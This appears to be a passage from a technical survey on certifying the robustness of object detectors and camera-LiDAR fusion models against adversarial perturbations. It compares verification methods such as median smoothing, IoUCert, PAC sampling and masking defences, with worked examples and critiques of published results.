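The two-input network shows how this can happen even when every certificate is correct. At (1, 0) the output is 1.5 and the certified ℓ2 radius is 0.75. An attacker who moves the input to (0, 0), a distance of 1, changes the output to −0.5. The network now gives the wrong answer, with a valid certified radius of 0.25. The original certificate is still true, because the change was larger than 0.75, but a user who sees only the altered input cannot know that.

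Cullen and colleagues add that attackers can use certificates as a guide. An attacker can use a published radius, for example, to rule out changes too small to be worth trying. More careful arithmetic solves neither problem. Brau and colleagues point out that certifying correctness would require access to the true answer at run time, and that no current method comes close to providing it.

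## Certifying object detectors

An image classifier returns one label, while an object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. A small change to the image can move a box, change its class, remove it, or create a box where there is no object. A certificate for a detector has to state which of these failures it rules out, and most rule out only some of them.

### From candidate boxes to detections

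A detector works in two stages. First, a neural network proposes a fixed number of candidate boxes. For an image of 640 by 640 pixels, some versions of YOLO ("You Only Look Once", a widely used family of detectors) propose 25,200. Each candidate has a position, a size, a confidence score and a probability for every class. Most are wrong or are duplicates, so the second stage, non-maximum suppression (NMS), thins them out:

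1. Discard every box with a confidence below a threshold, such as 0.25.
2. Keep the remaining box with the highest confidence.
3. Discard all other boxes of the same class that overlap it by more than a second threshold, such as 0.45.
4. Return to step 2 until no boxes are left to process.

The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap.

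Non-maximum suppression (NMS) can turn a tiny change in a score into a large change in the output. Suppose one candidate box fits a pedestrian almost perfectly and has a confidence of 0.80, while a second has a confidence of 0.79 and an IoU of 0.45 with the pedestrian's true box. The two candidates overlap by 0.5, so NMS keeps only the first, which has the higher score. If noise raises the second score by 0.02, NMS keeps the poor box instead, although neither box has moved. Certifying each box separately would therefore not be enough to certify the detector's output.

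### What a certificate could promise

Researchers usually count a detection as correct if it has the right class and an IoU of at least τ with the true box, where τ is often 0.5. Four properties can then be required for every image in the perturbation region:

- The object stays detected: at least one box that survives NMS is correct.
- The box stays accurate: the best IoU among surviving boxes of the right class never falls below a stated number.
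- The class holds: no surviving box that overlaps an object by at least τ has the wrong class.
- No false object appears: every surviving box overlaps some true object by at least τ.

*Formal Verification of Deep Neural Networks for Object Detection* (Elboher, Raviv et al., 2024) calls the corresponding failures misdetection, misclassification and overdetection. With exactly one true box and one predicted box, misdetection and overdetection are the same event, because a box that misses the object also marks a place with no object. Experiments with a single predicted box therefore can't test whether extra boxes appear.

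### The worst box within given limits

After a verifier bounds how far each edge of a predicted box can move, it must convert these limits into a bound on the IoU. A careless conversion can make that bound too loose to prove robustness, even when the edge limits are tight enough.

Let the true box be 10 by 10. The predicted box matches it on the original image, but each of its four edges may move by up to 1 in either direction when the image is perturbed. The IoU is lowest when all four edges move inwards. The predicted box is then 8 by 8 and lies inside the true one, so the IoU is 64/100, or 0.64. If all four edges move outwards, the IoU is 100/144, or about 0.69.

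Naive interval arithmetic bounds each quantity separately. The intersection is at least 64 and the predicted area is at most 144. The union is the sum of the two areas minus the intersection, so it is at most 100 + 144 − 64 = 180. This gives a lower bound on the IoU of 64/180, or about 0.36, which is too low to certify the detection at τ = 0.5. The bound is loose because it combines the intersection of the smallest box with the area of the largest. The same method gives an upper bound of 100/64, or about 1.56, although no IoU can exceed 1.

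The exact minimum IoU is easy to compute because moving one edge away from the corresponding true edge, in either direction, never raises the IoU. The minimum therefore occurs with every edge at one of its two limits, so only 2⁴ = 16 boxes need checking. The maximum occurs with every edge as close as possible to the corresponding true edge.

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), in *Verification for Object Detection*, introduced interval bounds designed for intersection over union (IoU) and tested them on runways and handwritten digits. Elboher and colleagues later compared these bounds with naive IoU bounds on 680 digit problems. Using plain interval propagation through the network, they proved 102 detections robust with the naive bounds and 182 with the improved ones. With tighter bounds on the network's outputs, the figures were 207 and 240.

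### Median smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network, but its basic form certifies a vote between classes, and the position of a box is a number. Averaging this number over noisy copies of the image gives a weak guarantee. Suppose an edge can lie anywhere between 0 and 640 pixels and its average position is 320. With noise of σ = 0.25 and an ℓ2 perturbation of up to 0.36, the average is guaranteed only to stay between 48 and 592, even if every noisy copy gives the same position, because the bound has to allow for rare copies with extreme values.

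Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, use the median instead. Whether an edge lies to the left of a given pixel is a yes-or-no question, so the smoothing theorem limits how far a perturbation can change the share of noisy copies that answer yes. For a perturbation of up to ε, the median stays between two percentiles of the positions found on noisy copies of the original image:

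lower percentile = Φ(−ε/σ), upper percentile = Φ(ε/σ)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below z standard deviations. For ε = 0.36 and σ = 0.25, the two percentiles are the 7.5th and 92.5th. If the middle 85% of predictions on noisy copies place the edge within 3 pixels of the median, no perturbation in the ball can move the median by more than 3 pixels, however far off the other 15% are.

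The certificate represents each box as four edges and a class label, bounds all five separately, and takes the worst of the 16 boxes formed by combining the edge bounds. It certifies the label only if the label's upper and lower bounds are equal. Because the method treats the whole detector as a black box, it covers non-maximum suppression (NMS) without separate analysis.

Boxes from different noisy copies of an image are hard to match. If noise makes the detector report an extra dog at the top of the list in some copies, every later box moves down one place, and the third entry is sometimes a car and sometimes a bus. Chiang and colleagues reduce this problem by sorting the boxes by position and dividing them into bins by class and by cell of a 3 by 3 grid, so that an extra dog cannot shift the entries for cars. They also run a denoiser on each noisy copy before detection.

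The results below are for YOLOv3 on 5,000 images from COCO, a standard dataset of everyday scenes. Average precision combines the share of returned boxes that are correct with the share of true objects found, over a range of confidence thresholds. Certified average precision is a lower bound on average precision under any ℓ2 perturbation of size up to 0.36, which could change 100 pixel values by about 9 brightness steps each.

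| Detector | Average precision | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Original YOLOv3 | 48.7% | – |
| Smoothed, sorted by confidence, no bins | 17.6% | 1.2% |
| Smoothed, sorted by position, both kinds of bin | 32.0% | 4.2% |
| The same without the denoiser | 9.5% | 0.4% |

Smoothing thus reduces accuracy on unaltered images by a third and certifies very little. Mask R-CNN and Faster R-CNN were slightly more accurate than YOLOv3 before smoothing, but their certified accuracy was below 2%.

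The smoothed detector may be much more robust than its certified bound guarantees. An attack lowered the share of objects it found by only 1.1%, and Chiang and colleagues conclude that their bound is probably loose. But the attack was not a strong test, because it took only 20 steps and estimated each gradient from five noisy copies of the image.

Certifying each image takes 2,000 runs of the detector, and the risk of error grows with the number of bounds. An image with 20 boxes requires 200 bounds, two for each box's label and two for each of its four edges. If each bound had a 0.1% chance of being wrong, as is usual for a single classification, the chance of at least one error could reach 20%. Chiang and colleagues set the chance at 0.001% per bound, which keeps the total below 0.2%.

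The problem is worse in segmentation, where a network labels every pixel. In *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021) correct for the number of simultaneous tests and let the model abstain on unstable pixels, so that one unstable pixel doesn't invalidate the certificate for the others. They certified up to 88% of pixels as correct on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes. A detector needs the sorting and the bins because it has no fixed grid of outputs to certify in this way.

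### Encoding the IoU test for existing verifiers

Deterministic methods keep the original network and prove a property of its outputs. Most verifiers cannot divide one variable by another, so Elboher and colleagues rewrite the requirement IoU > τ without a division:

intersection − τ · union > 0

They add layers to the end of the network that compute the left side, and give the extended network to α,β-CROWN. In the 10 by 10 example with τ = 0.5, the smallest true value is 64 − 0.5 · 100 = 14. Naive intervals give 64 − 0.5 · 180 = −26, so the bound is still loose after removing the division. The verifier also has to track how the two areas depend on the same edges, and each area is a product of two uncertain lengths.

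For misclassification, the method checks the box and the class separately. It gives each check a time limit and doubles the limit until it proves both properties or finds one counterexample.

The networks have two or three convolutional layers followed by two or three fully connected layers, and each returns a single bounding box. The runway network has 17 million parameters, but its average IoU on unaltered images is only 0.52, which leaves little room for perturbation.

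The method of Elboher and colleagues settled about 70% more problems than the best version of the interval method. The advantage comes entirely from counterexamples, which the interval method does not look for. On the digits, their method found 183 proofs and 240 counterexamples, while the interval method found 240 proofs. On the runways, their method found 135 proofs and the interval method found 263. A user would do best to run both, starting with the fast interval bounds.

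The choice of τ also affects the results. On traffic signs with noise of up to 0.01 per pixel, the number of counterexamples among 100 images rose from 4 at τ = 0.5 to 28 at 0.6 and 58 at 0.7.

### IoUCert

Practical detectors such as SSD and many versions of YOLO start from anchors, which are boxes of preset sizes at preset places. The network predicts how to shift and stretch each anchor rather than predicting the edges of a box directly. In SSD, the width of the final box is the anchor's width multiplied by an exponential of the network's output. A verifier loses accuracy when it bounds this exponential with straight lines, and again when it computes a separate range for each edge.

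Brückner, Mercado and colleagues (2026), in *IoUCert*, avoid both losses with a change of coordinates. Each conversion function is strictly increasing, so limits on the network's outputs translate exactly into limits on the centre, width and height of the box. If z₀ and z₂ are the left and right edges, the constraints are

2c_min ≤ z₀ + z₂ ≤ 2c_max and w_min ≤ z₂ − z₀ ≤ w_max

where c is the horizontal position of the centre and w is the width. The vertical edges obey similar constraints.

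For example, suppose that the centre of the 10 by 10 box can move by up to 0.5 in each direction and that its width and height can vary between 9 and 11. Each edge can then move by up to 1, as before, so separate ranges for the edges again give a lowest IoU of 0.64. But all four edges cannot move inwards by 1 together, because the box would then be 8 wide, and its width must be at least 9. The actual minimum IoU is 0.81, for a 9 by 9 box inside the true box.

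This minimum can be found by checking at most 169 candidate boxes. In the plane of the left and right edges, the constraints form a tilted rectangle, and the lines where a predicted edge equals a true edge divide it into pieces. Along any side of a piece, with the top and bottom edges fixed, the IoU is a ratio of two linear functions. Such a ratio is monotonic, so its extremes lie at the ends of the side, where lines meet. There are at most 13 of these points: the 4 corners of the rectangle, 8 crossings between its sides and the true edges, and the true box itself. The top and bottom edges give at most another 13, so there are at most 13 × 13 = 169 combinations.

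The verifier must also determine which box the detector will return. If one box's confidence lies between 0.5 and 0.9 and another's between 0.7 and 0.8, either could have the higher confidence. IoUCert keeps every box that might have the highest confidence and certifies the image only if all of them have the right class, enough confidence and a high enough IoU. If the bounds are too loose to decide, branch and bound splits the problem.

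Brückner and colleagues tested this method on two runway detectors, SSD with 11.3 million parameters and YOLOv3-tiny with 8.7 million, using images of at most 128 by 128 pixels. The table shows how many of 50 images with correct detections the method certified at each perturbation size.

| Detector | Change | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, 128 × 128 | brightness | 40 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
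| SSD, 128 × 128 | contrast | 42 | 30 | 14 | 0 |
| YOLOv3-tiny, 64 × 64 | brightness | 50 | 50 | 47 | 28 |
| YOLOv3-tiny, 128 × 128 | brightness | 50 | 42 | 40 | 12 |
| YOLOv3-tiny, 128 × 128 | contrast | 50 | 43 | 40 | 0 |
| YOLOv3-tiny, 128 × 128 | horizontal motion blur | 50 | 50 | 50 | 49 |

Nearly all the remaining images have counterexamples. Of the 5,600 runs, including those on a simplified YOLOv2 and with other blur directions, only 3 ended without an answer. That is far better than usual for verifiers on networks of this size, mainly because each change varies only one parameter. The paper reports no results for independent changes to every pixel.

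The results for the largest changes need careful interpretation. A contrast change of 1 presumably includes a uniformly grey image, in which no detector could find a runway. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, an increase of 1 would turn a real photograph completely white, so the 28 certificates at that level would make sense only if pixel values can exceed the value for white.

Brückner and colleagues also made certification easier by replacing max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small patch, with average pooling, which is linear and needs no relaxation. This hardly changed the accuracy of the 64 by 64 network. For brightness changes of 0.3, the method certified 50 images with average pooling but only 15 with max pooling, for which 33 runs reached the 30-minute limit.

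The exact IoU bounds were more than 50% tighter than Cohen and colleagues' bounds, but for SSD at a brightness change of 0.1, they reduced the average time only from 739 to 731 seconds. Most of the computation goes into bounding the network, and branch and bound can compensate for looser IoU bounds by splitting a little more.

Instead of modeling NMS, IoUCert assumes that the detector returns only its highest-scoring box. The paper argues that this loses no generality when the image contains one object. That is true for finding the object, but not for ruling out false detections, because ordinary NMS could return the correct box and a second one elsewhere, and IoUCert would still certify the image. The method also doesn't yet support detectors that use attention layers or lack anchors, so it excludes many newer versions of YOLO.

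### Sampling a full YOLO model

These verifiers cannot scale to full-sized detectors. Liu and colleagues estimate that even basic bound propagation on a YOLO model with 640 by 640 inputs can need more than 5,000 gigabytes of memory. They instead give a PAC guarantee about object disappearance for the original detector, including NMS. It guarantees that, under random perturbations of the image, the object stays detected with at least a stated probability.

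The first of the method's three steps estimates the range of the network's outputs before non-maximum suppression (NMS). It runs the network on 30,000 random perturbations and records the largest change in each output, which gives a box-shaped set around the original outputs. It then draws 5,000 fresh perturbations and stretches the set by a single factor until it contains all of their outputs. Because only this factor is fitted to the fresh samples, the number of samples needed does not depend on the number of outputs. With 99% confidence, the set contains the outputs for at least 99% of perturbations.

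The second step checks NMS over the entire set. It looks for a candidate box that always has the right class, enough confidence and an IoU of at least τ. Any other box of that class that can suppress it must also be accurate enough. This condition excludes the pedestrian example above. The check uses an optimisation solver without sampling and takes 4.9 seconds per object on average.

If the second step fails, it returns a set of outputs for which the object would disappear. The network might never produce these outputs, since the box-shaped set combines extremes that occur on different images. The third step draws 2,000 more samples to estimate how close the network's outputs can come to them. It then removes a ball around them from the box-shaped set and repeats the NMS check. Each repair weakens the guarantee, so Liu and colleagues allow only one. In total, the method uses 37,000 samples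 per object to give a 98% guarantee with 98% confidence.

The tests covered eight YOLO models on 100 COCO images with 527 objects, using uniform noise of up to 1/255 or 2/255 per pixel value. At larger radii, a few samples were usually enough to find a failure. The average run took 43 to 147 seconds, depending on the model. The method also works for other kinds of noise and, with a different check in the second step, for wrong classes and false objects. The evidence for false objects is limited to one model and ten images.

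If the complete detector keeps the object under each of 194 random perturbations, the basic count from the section on PAC guarantees establishes, with 98% confidence, that it keeps the object under at least 98% of perturbations. Liu and colleagues stress that a standard scenario method would need more than 11 million samples for the same guarantee. But that figure comes from fitting a separate number for each of the 25,200 candidate boxes, which is unnecessary because the property needs only one yes-or-no answer per object.

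The longer procedure is more cautious than sampling alone because it certifies an object only if every combination of outputs in the set is safe, including many that no sample produced. At 2/255, it rejected up to 14.8% of the objects that had survived a million random perturbations. It also gives lower, and therefore safer, estimates of the worst IoU than sampling alone, though without a formal guarantee against attacks.

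### Are the PAC certificates unsound?

Brückner and colleagues write that the PAC method of Liu and colleagues "suffers from unsound robustness certificates, even for small models". They are right by the definition of soundness for verifiers, because a PAC method can certify an input that has rare counterexamples in the perturbation region. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives no deterministic guarantee.

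To check the certificates, Liu and colleagues tested every object with a million new random perturbations and counted it as robust or not robust. For YOLO11m at 1/255, the method had certified about five of the 164 objects that were not robust. This false-positive rate of 3.0% was the highest for any of the models. Of all the objects certified for YOLO11m at 1/255, 98.6% were robust.

Even these five certificates may be valid. An object seems to count as not robust if even one of the million perturbations makes it disappear, but the guarantee allows a failure rate of up to 2%, or 20,000 in a million. The paper doesn't report the failure rates, so the false positives neither support nor refute the PAC claim, whose proof requires only independent samples from the stated distribution.

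A user who reads "safe" in the PAC sense as protection against attacks would be badly misled. On YOLO11x at 1/255, the worst IoU found with a million random perturbations differed from the worst found by a 20-step attack by 0.54 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the three-step method the difference was 0.49, some of which may come from overcautious bounds. Random sampling can hardly overstate the damage, so most of the 0.54 must be damage that random noise did not reveal.

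Liu and colleagues also compare their method with median smoothing and find similar or slightly better results under random noise. That test measures the guarantee a PAC certificate provides, but it doesn't account for median smoothing's guarantee against every perturbation in its ball, including those an attacker would choose.

### Patches that hide objects

Physical attacks on detectors mostly use patches. Chiang and colleagues describe printed patches that deceived person detectors and clothing that hid its wearer from them. One attack works with a patch that does not touch the object. None of the certificates above covers such attacks, and Chiang and colleagues leave patches to future work.

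*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) applies the masking idea behind PatchCleanser to detectors. It runs an ordinary detector on many copies of the image, each with a different part covered, and pools the detected boxes. The patch cannot affect a copy whose mask covers it completely, so any object the detector finds in that copy also appears in the pooled result. To certify an object, ObjectSeeker checks that for every possible position of the patch, some mask covers the patch and still lets the detector find the object.

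Pooling the boxes from all masked copies prevents an attacker from hiding an object but not from creating a false detection, because a false box in any copy can enter the result. The box that remains for a real object may also fit badly, since the mask can cover part of the object. A patch in the middle of a pedestrian is the hardest case because any mask that covers the patch also hides part of the pedestrian.

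An earlier defence, Xiang and Mittal's *DetectorGuard* (2021), uses a patch-resistant classifier to detect signs of objects across the image and compares them with the detector's boxes. If it finds signs of an object where there is no box, it raises an alarm. It guarantees that an attacker cannot hide a certified object without triggering the alarm. A car or aircraft would still need a safe way to respond to the alarm.

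### Network size, region and guarantee

| Approach | Largest detectors tested | Region | Guarantee | Treatment of NMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median smoothing | full YOLOv3, Mask R-CNN | ℓ2 ball of radius 0.36 | every perturbation, for the smoothed detector, with a small sampling risk | included |
| IoU test as extra layers | 17 million parameters, one box | ℓ∞ balls | every perturbation, deterministic | none |
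| IoUCert | 11.3 million parameters, 128 × 128 pixels | brightness, contrast, motion blur | every perturbation, deterministic | highest-scoring box only |
| PAC verification | full YOLO models, 640 × 640 pixels | ℓ∞ balls of 1/255 and 2/255 | 98% of random perturbations, with 98% confidence | included |
| Masking | full detectors | one patch | no hidden objects, deterministic | included |

Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a detector is to certify. The single-box runway network has more parameters than IoUCert's SSD, but it is simpler to analyse because it is much shallower and has no anchors. The more important difference is between methods that analyse the network's internals, which are limited to small images with one object, and methods that only run the network. The latter handle full-sized detectors, but they have to change the detector, accept rare failures or restrict the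 attack to a patch. None of these methods gives a deterministic certificate for an unmodified detector with several objects, NMS and independent changes to every pixel.

### Finding a runway

Runway detection has become the standard test case for deterministic methods, partly because a landing image normally contains one runway. Four of the studies above use LARD, a public set of landing-approach images. In one counterexample from Brückner and colleagues, a small change to such an image reduced the IoU of YOLOv3-tiny's box from 0.89 to 0.11.

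A valid IoU certificate may not be enough for a landing system. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) describes a system that first finds the runway and then uses its corners to estimate the aircraft's position and orientation. This estimate becomes unreliable when fewer than three corners are visible. In the 10 by 10 example, the worst box has an IoU of 0.64 and would pass at τ = 0.5, but it lies inside the true box and cuts off all four corners.

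The paper therefore adds a second measure, intersection over area, which divides the intersection by the area of the true box. It equals 1 only if the predicted box covers the whole runway. A detection counts as robust if this measure is 1 and the IoU is at least τ, which rules out boxes that are much too large.

A designer can meet both conditions by enlarging the predicted box. If each edge in the example can move by up to 1, adding a margin of 1 on every side guarantees that the box covers the runway. The enlarged box is at most 14 by 14, so the IoU is at least 100/196, or about 0.51. If each edge could move by up to 1.1, guaranteeing coverage would require a margin of at least 1.1, which would lower the minimum IoU to 0.48 or less, so no margin could satisfy both conditions at τ = 0.5.

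Conformal prediction measures the detector's errors on a set of labelled images and picks a margin large enough to cover the runway in a chosen share of future images, provided they resemble the labelled ones. This guarantee is an average over images, so it does not ensure coverage under every small change to one image. A verifier's bounds on how far the predicted box's edges can move would supply a margin that does.

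## Certifying systems that combine several sensors

Many self-driving cars carry both a camera and a LiDAR. The camera records colour and fine detail but measures distance poorly. The LiDAR measures distance by timing laser pulses, and returns a point cloud, which is a list of the positions where the pulses hit something. Sensor fusion combines their data in one perception model. A certificate for such a model has to specify which pairs of image and point cloud it covers.

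### Regions that span two sensors

A single norm ball around the combined data makes little sense because the units differ. Pixel values run from 0 to 1 and positions are in metres, so the ball would treat turning one pixel value from black to white as equal to moving a point by one metre. The simplest alternative gives each sensor its own ball:

‖Δ_C‖ ≤ ε_C and ‖Δ_L‖ ≤ ε_L

Δ_C is the change to the camera image, and Δ_L is the change to the LiDAR point cloud. This region models an attacker who can tamper with both sensors. If the attacker can reach only the camera, ε_L is zero.

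Two balls describe a physical event badly. When the car ahead turns by 10°, a corner 2.5 metres from its centre moves by 0.44 metres, and the other points on the car move with it. The total change is far larger than any ball that current methods can certify. The balls also contain pairs that no turn produces, such as an image of a slightly turned car with a point cloud of a straight one. A better region for this event has one shared parameter, the angle z:

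{(T_C(z), T_L(z)) : −10° ≤ z ≤ 10°}

where T_C(z) and T_L(z) are what the two sensors would record at angle z. This region is a curve that contains only consistent pairs, so a certificate for it does not cover an attacker who alters one sensor's data.

### Different noise for each sensor

Randomised smoothing can deal with the units by adding noise of strength σ_C to the image and σ_L to the point cloud. Dividing each sensor's data by its own σ turns both into standard Gaussian noise, and the usual proof then applies to the rescaled data. If the leading class gets a share p of the votes, it keeps its majority as long as

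‖Δ_C‖² / σ_C² + ‖Δ_L‖² / σ_L² < Φ⁻¹(p)²

With p = 0.99, σ_C = 0.25 and σ_L = 0.1 metres, this certifies a camera-only change of up to 0.58 or a LiDAR-only change of up to 0.23 metres. If the attacker splits the budget equally between the two sensors, the limits are 0.41 for the camera and 0.16 metres for the LiDAR. Each limit is an ℓ2 length over all of that sensor's data, so if 10,000 LiDAR points move equally within the 0.16-metre limit, each can move by only 1.6 millimetres.

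Certifying each of the two sensors separately does not certify the system against an attack on both. An attacker who changes the image by almost 0.58 and the point cloud by almost 0.23 metres stays within both single-sensor limits, but in the worst case the leading class's share falls from 99% to 17%. In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that the same problem arises when one input is continuous and the other is discrete, such as text, and derive a joint certificate for such mixtures. They name sensor fusion as a possible use. The certificate could suit LiDAR, where an attacker may move some points and add others.

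The main experiments tested a filter that flags harmful combinations of text and image. The average certified ℓ2 radius for the image was 3.99 with the text fixed, and 3.76 when the attacker could also add one token. These radii are large mainly because the filter flags an input if more than 0.0046% of its noisy copies look unsafe. At that threshold and σ = 1, an input flagged in half of its noisy copies gets a radius of 3.9, whereas a majority vote would give it zero. With such a low threshold, a car's braking system would probably brake constantly. Each certificate covering both text and image took about 500 seconds on an H100 GPU, compared with 156 for the image alone.

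### Moving a car in both sensors at once

Huang, Chu and colleagues, in *COMMIT* (2025), certify camera-LiDAR detectors against physical changes. They consider a car ahead that turns by up to 30° either way, or whose distance varies between 10 and 15 metres. The method combines median smoothing with a grid of angles or distances, like the grid that TSS uses for rotated images:

1. Record the image and point cloud at angles 0.1° apart.
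2. Bound how far the data at any angle in between can lie from the data at a grid angle. Call the bounds M_C for images and M_L for point clouds.
3. At each grid angle, run the detector on 1,000 noisy copies and find a low percentile of its confidence that the car is there.

The median confidence at every angle in the range is at least the lowest of these percentiles. The percentile to use is

Φ(−√(M_C² / σ_C² + M_L² / σ_L²))

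If M_C were 0.1, M_L were 0.05 and both σ were 0.25, this would be the 33rd percentile. A finer grid brings the percentile closer to the median but requires more detector runs. The 60° range already requires 600,000 runs per scene.

The second step assumes that no two images within a small enough interval differ more than the images at its ends. An earlier version of *COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) supports this assumption with randomly chosen pairs of images but does not prove it. In the theorem, the nearest grid image and the nearest grid point cloud are also chosen separately, but the proof requires one grid angle that is close for both. The program's computed bound avoids this gap by comparing the two ends of the same interval.

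Median smoothing also gives a range for each of the seven numbers that describe a 3D box: the three coordinates of its centre, its width, height and length, and its angle. To turn these ranges into a bound on the IoU, the method draws an outline around every possible footprint of the box and counts all the area between this outline and the true footprint against the overlap. The resulting bound is sound but loose. Suppose a box 4 metres long and 2 metres wide has the right size and angle, but its position may be off by up to 0.2 metres in either direction along its length. The lowest possible IoU is 0.90, but the method deducts an overhang at both ends and returns 0.82.

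Huang and colleagues tested five detectors in the driving simulator CARLA, using 62 scenes for each kind of change. The images were only 64 by 87 pixels. Without any change, every detector found the car in every scene. The table shows the share of scenes certified with 95% confidence. "Detected" means the detector found the car with a confidence of at least 0.8, and "IoU" means the IoU was at least 0.5.

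| Detector | Sensors | Detected, ±10° | Detected, ±30° | IoU, ±10° | IoU, ±30° | Detected, 10–15 m | IoU, 10–15 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | camera | 75.8% | 75.8% | 0% | 0% | 27.4% | 0% |
| SECOND | LiDAR | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs | both | 88.7% | 50.0% | 100% | 53.2% | 61.3% | 48.4% |
| FocalsConv | both | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MVX-Net | both | 100% | – | 0% | 0% | 85.5% | 0% |

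Two entries are questionable. For MVX-Net at ±30°, the paper reports a certified share of 99.71% but only 93.55% under attack. A valid certified share cannot exceed the share under attack, and no whole number of scenes out of 62 gives 99.71%. SECOND's 100% for IoU conflicts with a table in the earlier version, which reports 0% at the same angles for 15 of the 62 scenes.

Some of the 0% certified shares reflect loose bounds, and others reflect real failures. The attack tries 6,000 angles, 0.01° apart, and should miss little because only the angle varies. Under this attack, the smoothed MVX-Net kept an IoU of at least 0.5 in every scene, so its 0% certified share is mostly due to loose bounds. FocalsConv also stayed at or above 0.5 in every scene at ±10°, but at ±15° its IoU fell below 0.5 in every scene.

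The best fusion model leads in most columns, which supports Huang and colleagues' conclusion that fusion models are more robust than single-sensor models, but the advantage depends on the model and the noise. At ±30° with σ = 0.25 for both sensors, the fusion model CLOCs certifies detection in 50.0% of scenes, while the camera-only MonoCon certifies it in 75.8%. With σ = 0.5, CLOCs rises to 79.0% and MonoCon falls to 30.7%. The experiments always used the same σ for both sensors, but the theorem allows different ones, which might improve the results. SECOND's zeros for detection at different angles are partly due to the confidence threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 instead of 0.8, it certifies every scene up to ±25° and 62.9% at ±30°.

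The method needs the sensor data at every grid angle, which a simulator can supply. A recording from a real drive shows the car at only one angle at a time, so certifying a real scene would require a model of what both sensors would have recorded at the other angles.

### A few altered elements in each input

Wang, Fu and colleagues, in *MMCert* (2024), cover an attacker who can change a limited number of elements in each input to any values. An element can be a pixel, a video frame or a 3D point. The defence draws k₁ of the n₁ elements of the first input and k₂ of the n₂ elements of the second at random, runs the model on this sample, and takes a majority vote over many samples. If the attacker alters r₁ and r₂ elements, a sample contains none of them with probability

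s = [C(n₁ − r₁, k₁) / C(n₁, k₁)] · [C(n₂ − r₂, k₂) / C(n₂, k₂)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k elements from n. Samples without altered elements get the same label as before. The attack can therefore lower the leading class's share of the votes by at most 1 − s and raise a rival's by as much, so the label is safe if the lead is more than 2(1 − s).

In one test, Wang and colleagues applied the defence to a model that recognises emotions from 108 video frames and 79,380 audio values. Each sample kept 5 frames and 1,000 audio values. If the attacker changes eight elements of each input, s is 0.61 and the label must lead by 78 percentage points. The defence certified more than 40% of the test clips at this level, while an older defence that draws 3,000 elements from the two inputs pooled certified none.

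The difference follows from the formula. The pooled defence keeps about 3.8% of the combined input, or roughly four frames and 3,000 audio values. That is three times as many audio values and slightly fewer frames than the separate defence keeps, so its samples are more likely to contain an altered value. This raises the required lead to 92 points, but 100 samples can establish a lead of only about 83 points, even if they all produce the same prediction. For the same reason, the separate defence cannot certify nine changes to each input with 100 samples, though it could certify 11 with unlimited samples.

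The second test used a model that finds the road surface from a colour image and a depth image, each with 465,750 pixels. The defence kept 9,000 colour pixels and 1,000 depth pixels. When the attacker could alter more depth pixels than colour pixels, this 9:1 split certified more of the road than an equal split, because each altered pixel does less harm in an input the defence samples less. The experiments allowed up to 25 altered colour pixels and up to four times as many depth pixels. The altered pixels can be anywhere and take any values, but a sticker covering 2% of the image would alter more than 9,000 pixels.

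### Certificates for point clouds alone

An attacker targeting LiDAR can add, remove or move points. *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (Zhou, Wang and Chen, 2025) reviews earlier certificates for a limited number of altered points. PointGuard (2021) and PointCert (2023) classify many subsets of a point cloud and take a majority vote, so a few added or deleted points can affect only some of the votes. Other methods certify robustness to rotations of a whole object.

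Zhou and colleagues' method, FreqCert, certifies predictions against small movements of every point in an object. It links each point to its neighbours and uses a version of the Fourier transform to separate the object's broad shape from its fine detail. It draws 32 overlapping groups of 128 points, each favouring points that respond most strongly at similar frequencies, and takes a vote across the groups' predictions. On ModelNet40, a set of computer-designed objects with 1,024 points each, they report certificates up to a total ℓ2 movement of 0.12, or about 0.004 per point if all points move equally. Their smoothing baseline reached only 0.02.

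These certificates are doubtful. According to the theorem, the groups' votes do not change as long as the points move too little to switch groups. But movement within a group may still change the classifier's output. The formula for the radius contains no measure of the classifier's sensitivity, so a sufficiently sensitive classifier would break the guarantee.

The comparison with smoothing is also weaker than it looks. The baseline used σ = 0.5, at which any leading class with more than 51.6% of the votes gets a radius above 0.02. It certified nothing beyond 0.02, so the classifier could hardly recognise the noisy objects, and less noise might have worked better. Zhou and colleagues argue that smoothing is invalid for point clouds because small movements can change how a program filters and groups the points. However, the smoothing proof allows any base model, including one that contains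 these steps, as long as the number of input points stays the same.

### When a second sensor helps

For small changes, a simple model shows when a second sensor raises the guarantee. Suppose the fused margin is the sum of a camera part m_C and a LiDAR part m_L, with Lipschitz constants K_C and K_L. The prediction is safe if

m_C − K_C·ε_C + m_L − K_L·ε_L > 0

The camera alone would be safe up to ε_C = m_C / K_C. Adding the LiDAR raises this limit only if m_L is greater than K_L·ε_L, which means the LiDAR part could be certified by itself against changes up to ε_L. With m_C = 1 and K_C = 2, the camera alone is safe up to 0.5. Adding a LiDAR part with m_L = 0.6, K_L = 4 per metre and ε_L = 0.1 metres raises the limit to 0.6. If m_L is 0.2 instead, the limit falls to 0.4. If only the camera is under attack, ε_L is zero and any LiDAR part with a positive margin raises the limit.

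Certification is harder when an attacker controls one sensor completely. Suppose a system averages two confidences between 0 and 1, one from each sensor, and reports an object if the average exceeds a threshold. The attacker can hide a real object by setting one confidence to 0. The average is then at most 0.5, so the threshold must be below 0.5 to prevent this. The attacker can also invent an object by setting one confidence to 1, and preventing that requires a threshold of at least 0.5. No threshold prevents both attacks, but a majority vote among three sensors does if the other two are right.

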